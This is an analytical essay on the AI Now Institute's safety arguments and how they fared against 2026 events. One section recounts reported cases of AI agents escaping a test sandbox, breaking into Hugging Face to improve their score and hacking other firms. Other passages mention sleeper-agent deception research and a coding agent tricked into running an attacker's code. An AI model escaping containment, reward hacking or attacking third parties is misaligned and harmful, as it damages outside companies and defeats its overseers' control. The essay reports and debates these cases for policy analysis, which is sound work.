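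- Companies use red-teaming and general benchmarks in place of established ways of tracing how a particular system could fail.

They connect this to the arms race with China, in which some company leaders and safety advocates say the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead. If officials count speed as a benefit in itself, they will accept systems that they would otherwise reject. These systems bring new weaknesses, so a country that lowers its standards to beat a rival gives that rival more to attack. An enemy can poison the training data, extract sensitive information or attack a supplier. A model may also fail in the unfamiliar situations that war produces.

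This is plausible, but it depends on how much military advantage AI brings. Khlaaf and Myers West call the advantage unsubstantiated and do not estimate what a country would lose if it waited and its rival did not. They themselves define a threshold as a trade-off between risk and benefit, so they cannot leave out the benefit. They also blame "AI safety" proponents too broadly. The charge fits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote an article on keeping America's AI advantage, but not the people who had asked for a pause.

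Their history is also a little too flattering. Starr came from the nuclear industry, and he recommended a limit as well as estimating risks. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), AI Now's later report on nuclear regulation, describes how the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered two major safety studies to restore nuclear power's credibility. Experts and promoters evidently had considerable influence over nuclear safety too.

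Still, a nuclear operator cannot rewrite its own limit when a competitor gets ahead. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026 by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model.

### An example with numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate thresholds with safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade a protective system by how often it fails when somebody needs it. Guerra and Khlaaf use a looser figure, the 95 to 99 percent reliability they say engineers expect of nuclear systems. They set it beside an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered factual questions with a single correct answer, and both scored below 50 percent. Suppose that an operator relies on a model for 10,000 facts in a nuclear licence application:

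| Standard or system | Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4, the strictest level | 0.001–0.01% | 0.1–1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1–10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 10–100 |
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 100–1,000 |
| Nuclear systems, per Guerra and Khlaaf | 1–5% | 100–500 |
| GPT-4o and Claude, 2024 | over 50% | over 5,000 |

Guerra and Khlaaf themselves compare the models to nuclear systems. They do not mention the integrity levels or count the failures.

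The comparison is rough. A wrong fact in a draft is less serious than a reactor shutdown system that fails, because a reviewer can correct the draft. But reviewers would have to catch more than nine in ten errors to get from over 5,000 down to 500. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that they would, since people tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias) and small errors in fluent text are hard to spot. The error rate may be lower in practice, because people who write such tests tend to choose hard questions, and an engineer drafting an application could give the model the relevant documents. The scores are also two years old and don't show how a model from late 2026 would perform.

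In the 2026 interview, Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of AI in warfare at "30 to 60%" and gave no source. By her own principles, accuracy should be measured for a particular system doing a particular job.

### Nuclear regulation

*Fission for Algorithms*, which Khlaaf wrote with Sofia Guerra, came out in November 2025. Guerra has spent decades working with American, British and international nuclear regulators, according to the AI Now Institute's *New Work on AI Energy Infrastructure and Regulatory Safety*. AI companies wanted 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. *Fission for Algorithms* examines what governments and companies were doing to close that gap.

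In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. The first is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds risk in proportion to its size. The second is a rule based on that model, which requires operators to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, given cost and other factors. A related order cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence".

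This is the best evidence for the 2025 argument about arms races, because a government was trying to loosen an existing safety threshold and gave AI as one of its reasons. AI is not the whole explanation, since some scientists have long argued that the linear model exaggerates the danger of low doses. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the alternatives lack good human data and that international scientific bodies have repeatedly kept the model. Legal commentators at Just Security also describe a "dismantling of nuclear safety oversight" to speed up AI.

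Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using AI for licensing. Microsoft, Westinghouse and others were promoting language models to draft licensing documents. But a regulator asks for these documents to make the people responsible for a plant work out what could go wrong with it. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks the model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application, which a qualified engineer should not need to do. NASA researchers reviewed the literature on AI-written safety arguments and found no evidence that language models could produce them adequately. The academic paper *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) also warns that AI could leave operators and regulators less skilled.

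In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls for a federal ban on generative AI in that process. The ban goes further than the institute's own method requires. Drafting a licence document is a defined task, so a regulator could set an acceptable error rate, including for errors that survive human review, and require the vendor to prove that its system meets that rate.

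### The kill chain

In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, released *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project about military AI. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. AI Now says the project shows how militaries hand "life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that armies link several AI systems, each of which passes its mistakes to the next, whereas people imagine a single killer robot.

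If four systems in a row are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real errors are not independent, and a later system may catch an earlier mistake or make it worse, so an army would have to test the whole chain.

American commanders reply that people still make the decisions. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, one of them distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Khlaaf considers the distinction superficial in practice, because an operator under time pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends. Her example is an Israeli system that mistranslated the Arabic for "payment" as "payload" and put people on a target list. Somebody caught that error, so the case shows both that human review worked and why an army needs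 it.

More basically, armies may not keep the records needed to settle the argument. A US air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. According to Airwars, a military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in particular strikes. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

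AI Now also published *Double Agents* in July 2026, as part of its work on safety and security.

### General-purpose models and strategic behaviour

A failure rate is meaningful only for a defined use. An engineer can specify how often a pump must start when a reactor needs cooling, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. AI Now accepts this, and Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that nobody can certify such a model as safe in general and that each use needs its own assessment.

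This works well for a hospital or an army that buys a system for a stated purpose. It helps less when someone asks an ordinary chatbot to plan a cyberattack, since no one would submit that use for approval. Khlaaf and Myers West treat such misuse as an older kind of problem, like nuclear proliferation, and separate it from the hazards that safety engineers study. But someone still has to find out what a model could help people do, and capability evaluations are an attempt to do that. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that systematic safety methods could improve those evaluations.

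The emphasis on particular uses also fits poorly with AI Now's 2023 argument that developers should be regulated because customers cannot undo the choices built into a finished model. The FDA study keeps some duties for developers, including documentation and testing, but proposes no equivalent of drug approval for the model itself.

Alignment researchers have a different objection, that these methods were designed for passive machines such as valves, which cannot recognise a test. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would prove very little about a system that could recognise a test and behave differently. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats misalignment as a risk "beyond mere unreliability" that can develop in training without an enemy's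 involvement and may get worse as systems become more capable.

In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf answered that AI "only does what we tell it to do". She blames unwanted behaviour, including the cyberattacks that companies had described as autonomous, on imprecise instructions and reckless deployment. She thinks talk of rogue AI lets companies avoid responsibility. She is right that the companies should remain responsible, but holding them responsible does not help a tester detect the behaviour. Her explanation is also close to that of alignment researchers, who worry that developers will specify a goal badly and get a system that competently pursues the wrong thing.

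She and Myers West make a stronger point in the 2025 paper, which is that nobody can verify a company's assurance that a model will not "autonomously" undermine its safety measures, because the assurance has no agreed meaning and is not quantified. This is a serious weakness in the assurance, though a danger can be real even if nobody yet knows how to measure it.

Safety engineers also study the active parts of a system, including its human operators. After operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening in 1979 and switched off an essential safety system, the nuclear industry paid far more attention to human error. Security engineers plan for deliberate attackers. Guerra and Khlaaf themselves list "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour, among the threats to nuclear systems. They cite an alignment study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to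 deceive and found that the deception survived safety training.

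## The argument against AGI and its test by events, June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 AI Now published a second Landscape report, *Artificial Power*, with Kak and Myers West again among the authors. The report repeated the institute's 2023 diagnosis and argued that little had changed since, because Anthropic now relied on Amazon and Google much as OpenAI did on Microsoft. It also had a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2023 the institute had called AGI a fuzzy term and said little more about it, but now it treated AGI as one of the main reasons governments gave the industry what it wanted.

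### An argument that beats all others

The AI Now Institute writes in this chapter that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change anyway. By his reasoning, the world should build more data centres and let AGI find the solution. Unlike people who sold earlier technical fixes, those selling AGI don't have to explain how it would solve the problem.

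This argument holds up well, partly because it does not require AGI to be far away. Even if AGI arrived next year, Schmidt would still have to explain how AGI would get governments to agree.

AI Now's case against people who fear AGI is weaker. It writes that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It argues that their warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It also argues that the warnings imply the United States must keep such a dangerous technology from China, which feeds an arms race and stricter export controls.

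The chapter's evidence that warnings sell AI is little more than an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and a line from OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement about how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. Neither shows that anybody bought AI or invested in it because of a warning. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. This supports half of the argument, but the results don't show whether people then used AI more. On China, AI Now puts people who want export controls for safety's sake and people who want a worldwide pause together under "x-risk", though the first group may well contribute to the race and the second is trying to stop it.

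AI Now also objects to who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. AI Now argues that if AGI is about to transform every field, the people who build AI, or merely use it fluently, become the authorities on medicine and work, and the workers become "collateral damage". In one of the chapter's examples, researchers announced in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists soon criticised them for missing systematic errors. That is a good reason to have chemists check such results, but it has little to do with extinction, and Hinton could accept it without changing his position.

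### The technical premise

AI Now supported these arguments with evidence that AGI was not close. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84 percent thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve it. The institute dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because they measure only "a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". It also cited scholars such as Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who argue that AI cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

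Eighteen months later, this part of the chapter looks much weaker. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the result.

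Nobody knew the solutions to these problems, so the complaint about closed-ended questions does not apply to them. The new proofs count even more strongly against the claim that AI can only remix. Most proofs by people recombine known techniques, so if a sceptic called the new proofs remixes for doing the same, the claim would no longer distinguish models from mathematicians.

The survey holds up better, because it asked a different question. Researchers still disagree about what AGI would be, and AI companies have done more since 2025 than scale up the same methods, so the 76 percent may still be right. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody can check a cancer drug or a climate policy that way, and AI Now called the tests "poor proxies" for those promises. Still, a legislator who relied on this chapter in June 2025 would have been badly prepared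 for December 2026.

The claims about power hold up much better. In the introduction to *Artificial Power*, AI Now says its argument is true "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that it often doesn't. The chapter itself notes that AGI, if achieved, would further concentrate power in the companies that own the computing infrastructure. By that reasoning, the proofs make AI Now's main worry more serious. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results both came from models that nobody outside the companies can use.

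But more capable models do weaken the argument about advertising, which relied on the products being much less capable than the warnings implied. A company might still issue a true warning to help sales, but that motive would no longer be a reason to ignore the danger.

### Anthropic's pledge and Mythos

AI Now had three occasions to apply these arguments in 2026, and the first fit them well. In February Anthropic loosened its responsible scaling policy, which Myers West described to Marketplace as the core of the company's safety effort. By AI Now's account, she explained that the policy meant Anthropic would stop building its tools if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Khlaaf told CBC that Anthropic had always fallen short in preventing human harm, regardless of its reputation.

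AI Now had argued since 2023 that voluntary promises give way under commercial pressure, and in this case Anthropic, which had an unusually strong reputation for caution, weakened its main promise as its competitors pressed ahead. The argument is stronger if Anthropic's fears were sincere, because if the danger were only a marketing claim, the public would lose little when the company relaxed its precautions.

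In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said had found many software vulnerabilities, and said it would not release the model to the public. Khlaaf doubted the announcement from the first day. According to the AI Now Institute, she told The Observer that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or published its false-positive rate, which is how often it reported a flaw that did not exist. She told The Guardian that the announcement was "strategic", a way to show that Anthropic was "open for business". She also said that the limited release kept independent experts from testing the company's claims.

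Khlaaf asked the right technical questions. A tool that finds 100 real flaws and reports 10,000 false ones is much less useful, and less dangerous, than one that finds the same 100 and reports 20 false ones. But missing evidence only makes a claim unproven, and Khlaaf sometimes went further, as when she told the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks" in the story of an all-powerful Mythos. Three months later, another company's models found an unknown flaw and used it against their own developer. This made the general claim much easier to believe, though it did not verify Anthropic's figures.

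### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to Booth's TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the company had switched off their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. It ran them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found a flaw in that service, got into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke in and took information that helped them score higher. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible.

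Khlaaf blamed OpenAI, telling NBC News that the company had given the AI "a task with poor parameters". She told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures where companies run such tests, are "notoriously insecure". She said a model that can download packages is not sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

By September OpenAI had published its own account, and Khlaaf was blunter. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said OpenAI had given hundreds of agents an impossible task and the tools to attack their surroundings, then failed to monitor them. By her account, OpenAI admitted that it had skipped minimum precautions and that monitoring would easily have caught the problem. She called talk of rogue models "a convenient framing", as the AI Now Institute quotes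 her, because it excuses OpenAI and makes its products look unstoppable. She was not surprised that the agents had traded tips and written of sacrifice for the collective, since companies train agents to collaborate and the language reminded her of hackers' message boards from the early 2000s.

Others saw a loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, told NPR that the models had invented several techniques unknown to humans and that people were lucky the models could not cover their tracks (KSJD, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the incident, said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf rejected this outright.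 She said METR had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and should have concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the models never deviated from their goal and simply pursued it in an unexpected way, which researchers call reward hacking. Hobbhahn likewise told Scientific American that "rogue" fits only in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model developed malicious goals. Contrary to Soares's account, one expert in the same article thought the agent had not invented a wholly new method of hacking, but had stood out by exploiting several weaknesses together.

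Khlaaf is right that OpenAI was careless, and probably right that ordinary precautions would have stopped this intrusion. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked a real company to improve a test score. Khlaaf's explanation is that OpenAI trained them on hacking data and rewarded them for finishing tasks. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth roughly the same thing, saying that the company trains models to do "whatever it takes" and that nobody knows how to guarantee that they stop short of dangerous actions. This can be both misalignment, as the employee calls it, and negligence, as Khlaaf calls it.

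Later disclosures suggest that both the carelessness and the behaviour were widespread. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one. Khlaaf herself allows that people could build AI with "some sort of runaway and catastrophic effect", and compares this to Chernobyl, where the reactor ran out of control without being intelligent. This is a bigger concession than her tone suggests, because a runaway system can kill people whether or not it has intentions.

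### What each reading asks of the law

Both readings support rules that did not exist in July. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the intrusion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said the legislature's version would have covered this incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. People who fear loss of control have as much reason as AI Now to object to the weakening of the bill.

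They also agree that containment and monitoring need to improve. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits like those in aviation, nuclear power and finance, by auditors whom the company does not choose and who can see everything they need. She objects that METR's investigation was voluntary and that OpenAI decided what to hand over. She said she had never seen AI companies or safety organisations propose regulation as strict as that of nuclear power, which is unfair to some of them. Altman asked for a nuclear-style inspectorate in 2023, though OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a much milder bill.

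The readings differ over a company that has done everything a good security engineer would ask. On AI Now's account, it has fixed the fault that caused the July incident, but someone who fears loss of control expects the next model to find a way around the precautions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which wants America to prepare for human-level AI, told Booth that stronger containment is necessary but that even best practices may not be "really good enough". That concern is a reason for slower development and more research on alignment. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, told Politico that relying on the industry to regulate itself and ensure alignment would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety".

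On hacking, though, Khlaaf also wants to restrict what companies build. She thinks they should stop building models to construct attacks and put more effort into detecting intrusions and patching flaws. She distrusts the companies' offer to defend everyone, and said OpenAI was selling "the solution to the very problem they created". This is the best example of AI Now's advertising argument, because the company warning of the danger also sells protection against it. AI Now had also tested the product. "Friendly Fire", a demonstration it published in July, showed that an AI coding agent asked to scan open-source code for security holes could end up running an attacker's code.

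Part of her argument is about cost. She says an operation like this takes millions of dollars' worth of computing, so only a few AI companies and states can mount one, and states could already hire human hackers. That is a reasonable description of 2026. But if the price drops, the threat will no longer come mainly from the companies, and controlling them won't be enough.

### Organising from below

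While Khlaaf argued about engineering, Kak and Myers West were changing the institute's political strategy. In an interview after *Artificial Power* came out, excerpted by the institute, Kak said that government policy would not succeed "unless power is built from below", and that AI had to matter to people's material lives. In July 2025 AI Now helped organise a People's AI Action Plan, which more than 90 organisations launched just before the White House published its own plan. According to the institute, the coalition included unions, environmental justice groups and consumer advocates.

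AI Now then hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October 2026 with More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers labour. AI Now's *Press* page lists among the participants Lina Khan, who had brought AI Now's leaders into the FTC, and the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao. It also lists the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

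Data centres suit this strategy. They need land, power and permits, so local people can stop one without waiting for Congress. They are also part of the computing infrastructure that AI Now says the companies' dominance depends on. The campaign research by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggests that people respond more to nearby harms than to extinction. But a moratorium on building data centres does not require OpenAI to monitor its agents.

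AI Now continued to argue about framing in the national press. Kate Brennan, its senior director, joined a New York Times discussion of rules for AI companies on 26 October. According to the institute's summary, she steered the conversation from "abstract risk" to the harms of companies willing to gamble with people's lives and the economy. In a WIRED article on 10 November, Khlaaf separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in AI Now's words, and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Her view has some support among researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Their answers suggested that extinction was not their main concern. The survey measured only what people put first, so a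 researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction quite possible.

### The accord and the bills

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. AI Now's press page for 8 October to 10 November lists no item devoted to the accord or to the bills in Congress, although Myers West discussed regulation on C-SPAN in that period. Khlaaf had already made the obvious objection on 3 September, when she criticised voluntary audits by firms that the companies pick.

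Others made that objection. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports similar criticism of "self-policing".

In Congress, the Hugging Face incident gave supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the largest AI developers, a new argument. Rep. Obernolte's office released a statement that cited a system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version let companies decide whether to release a high-risk model, although the government could halt it afterwards. AI Now makes almost the same complaint about the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill closest to AI Now's comparison with drug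 approval. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

People who fear extinction have meanwhile moved towards AI Now's subject. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, coordinated a declaration with 34 principles. According to Dawn, its five themes include corporate accountability and avoiding concentration of power. The Verge Today reports that Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and is now president of the Signal Foundation, signed it alongside union leaders, evangelicals and Steve Bannon. The agreement is between individuals and on principles, and the two institutes still organise separately. None of the assembly's participants named on AI Now's press page represents a group that campaigns against extinction, and the Future of Life Institute held its own event, the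 Pro-Human Assembly, in Washington with more than 650 people.
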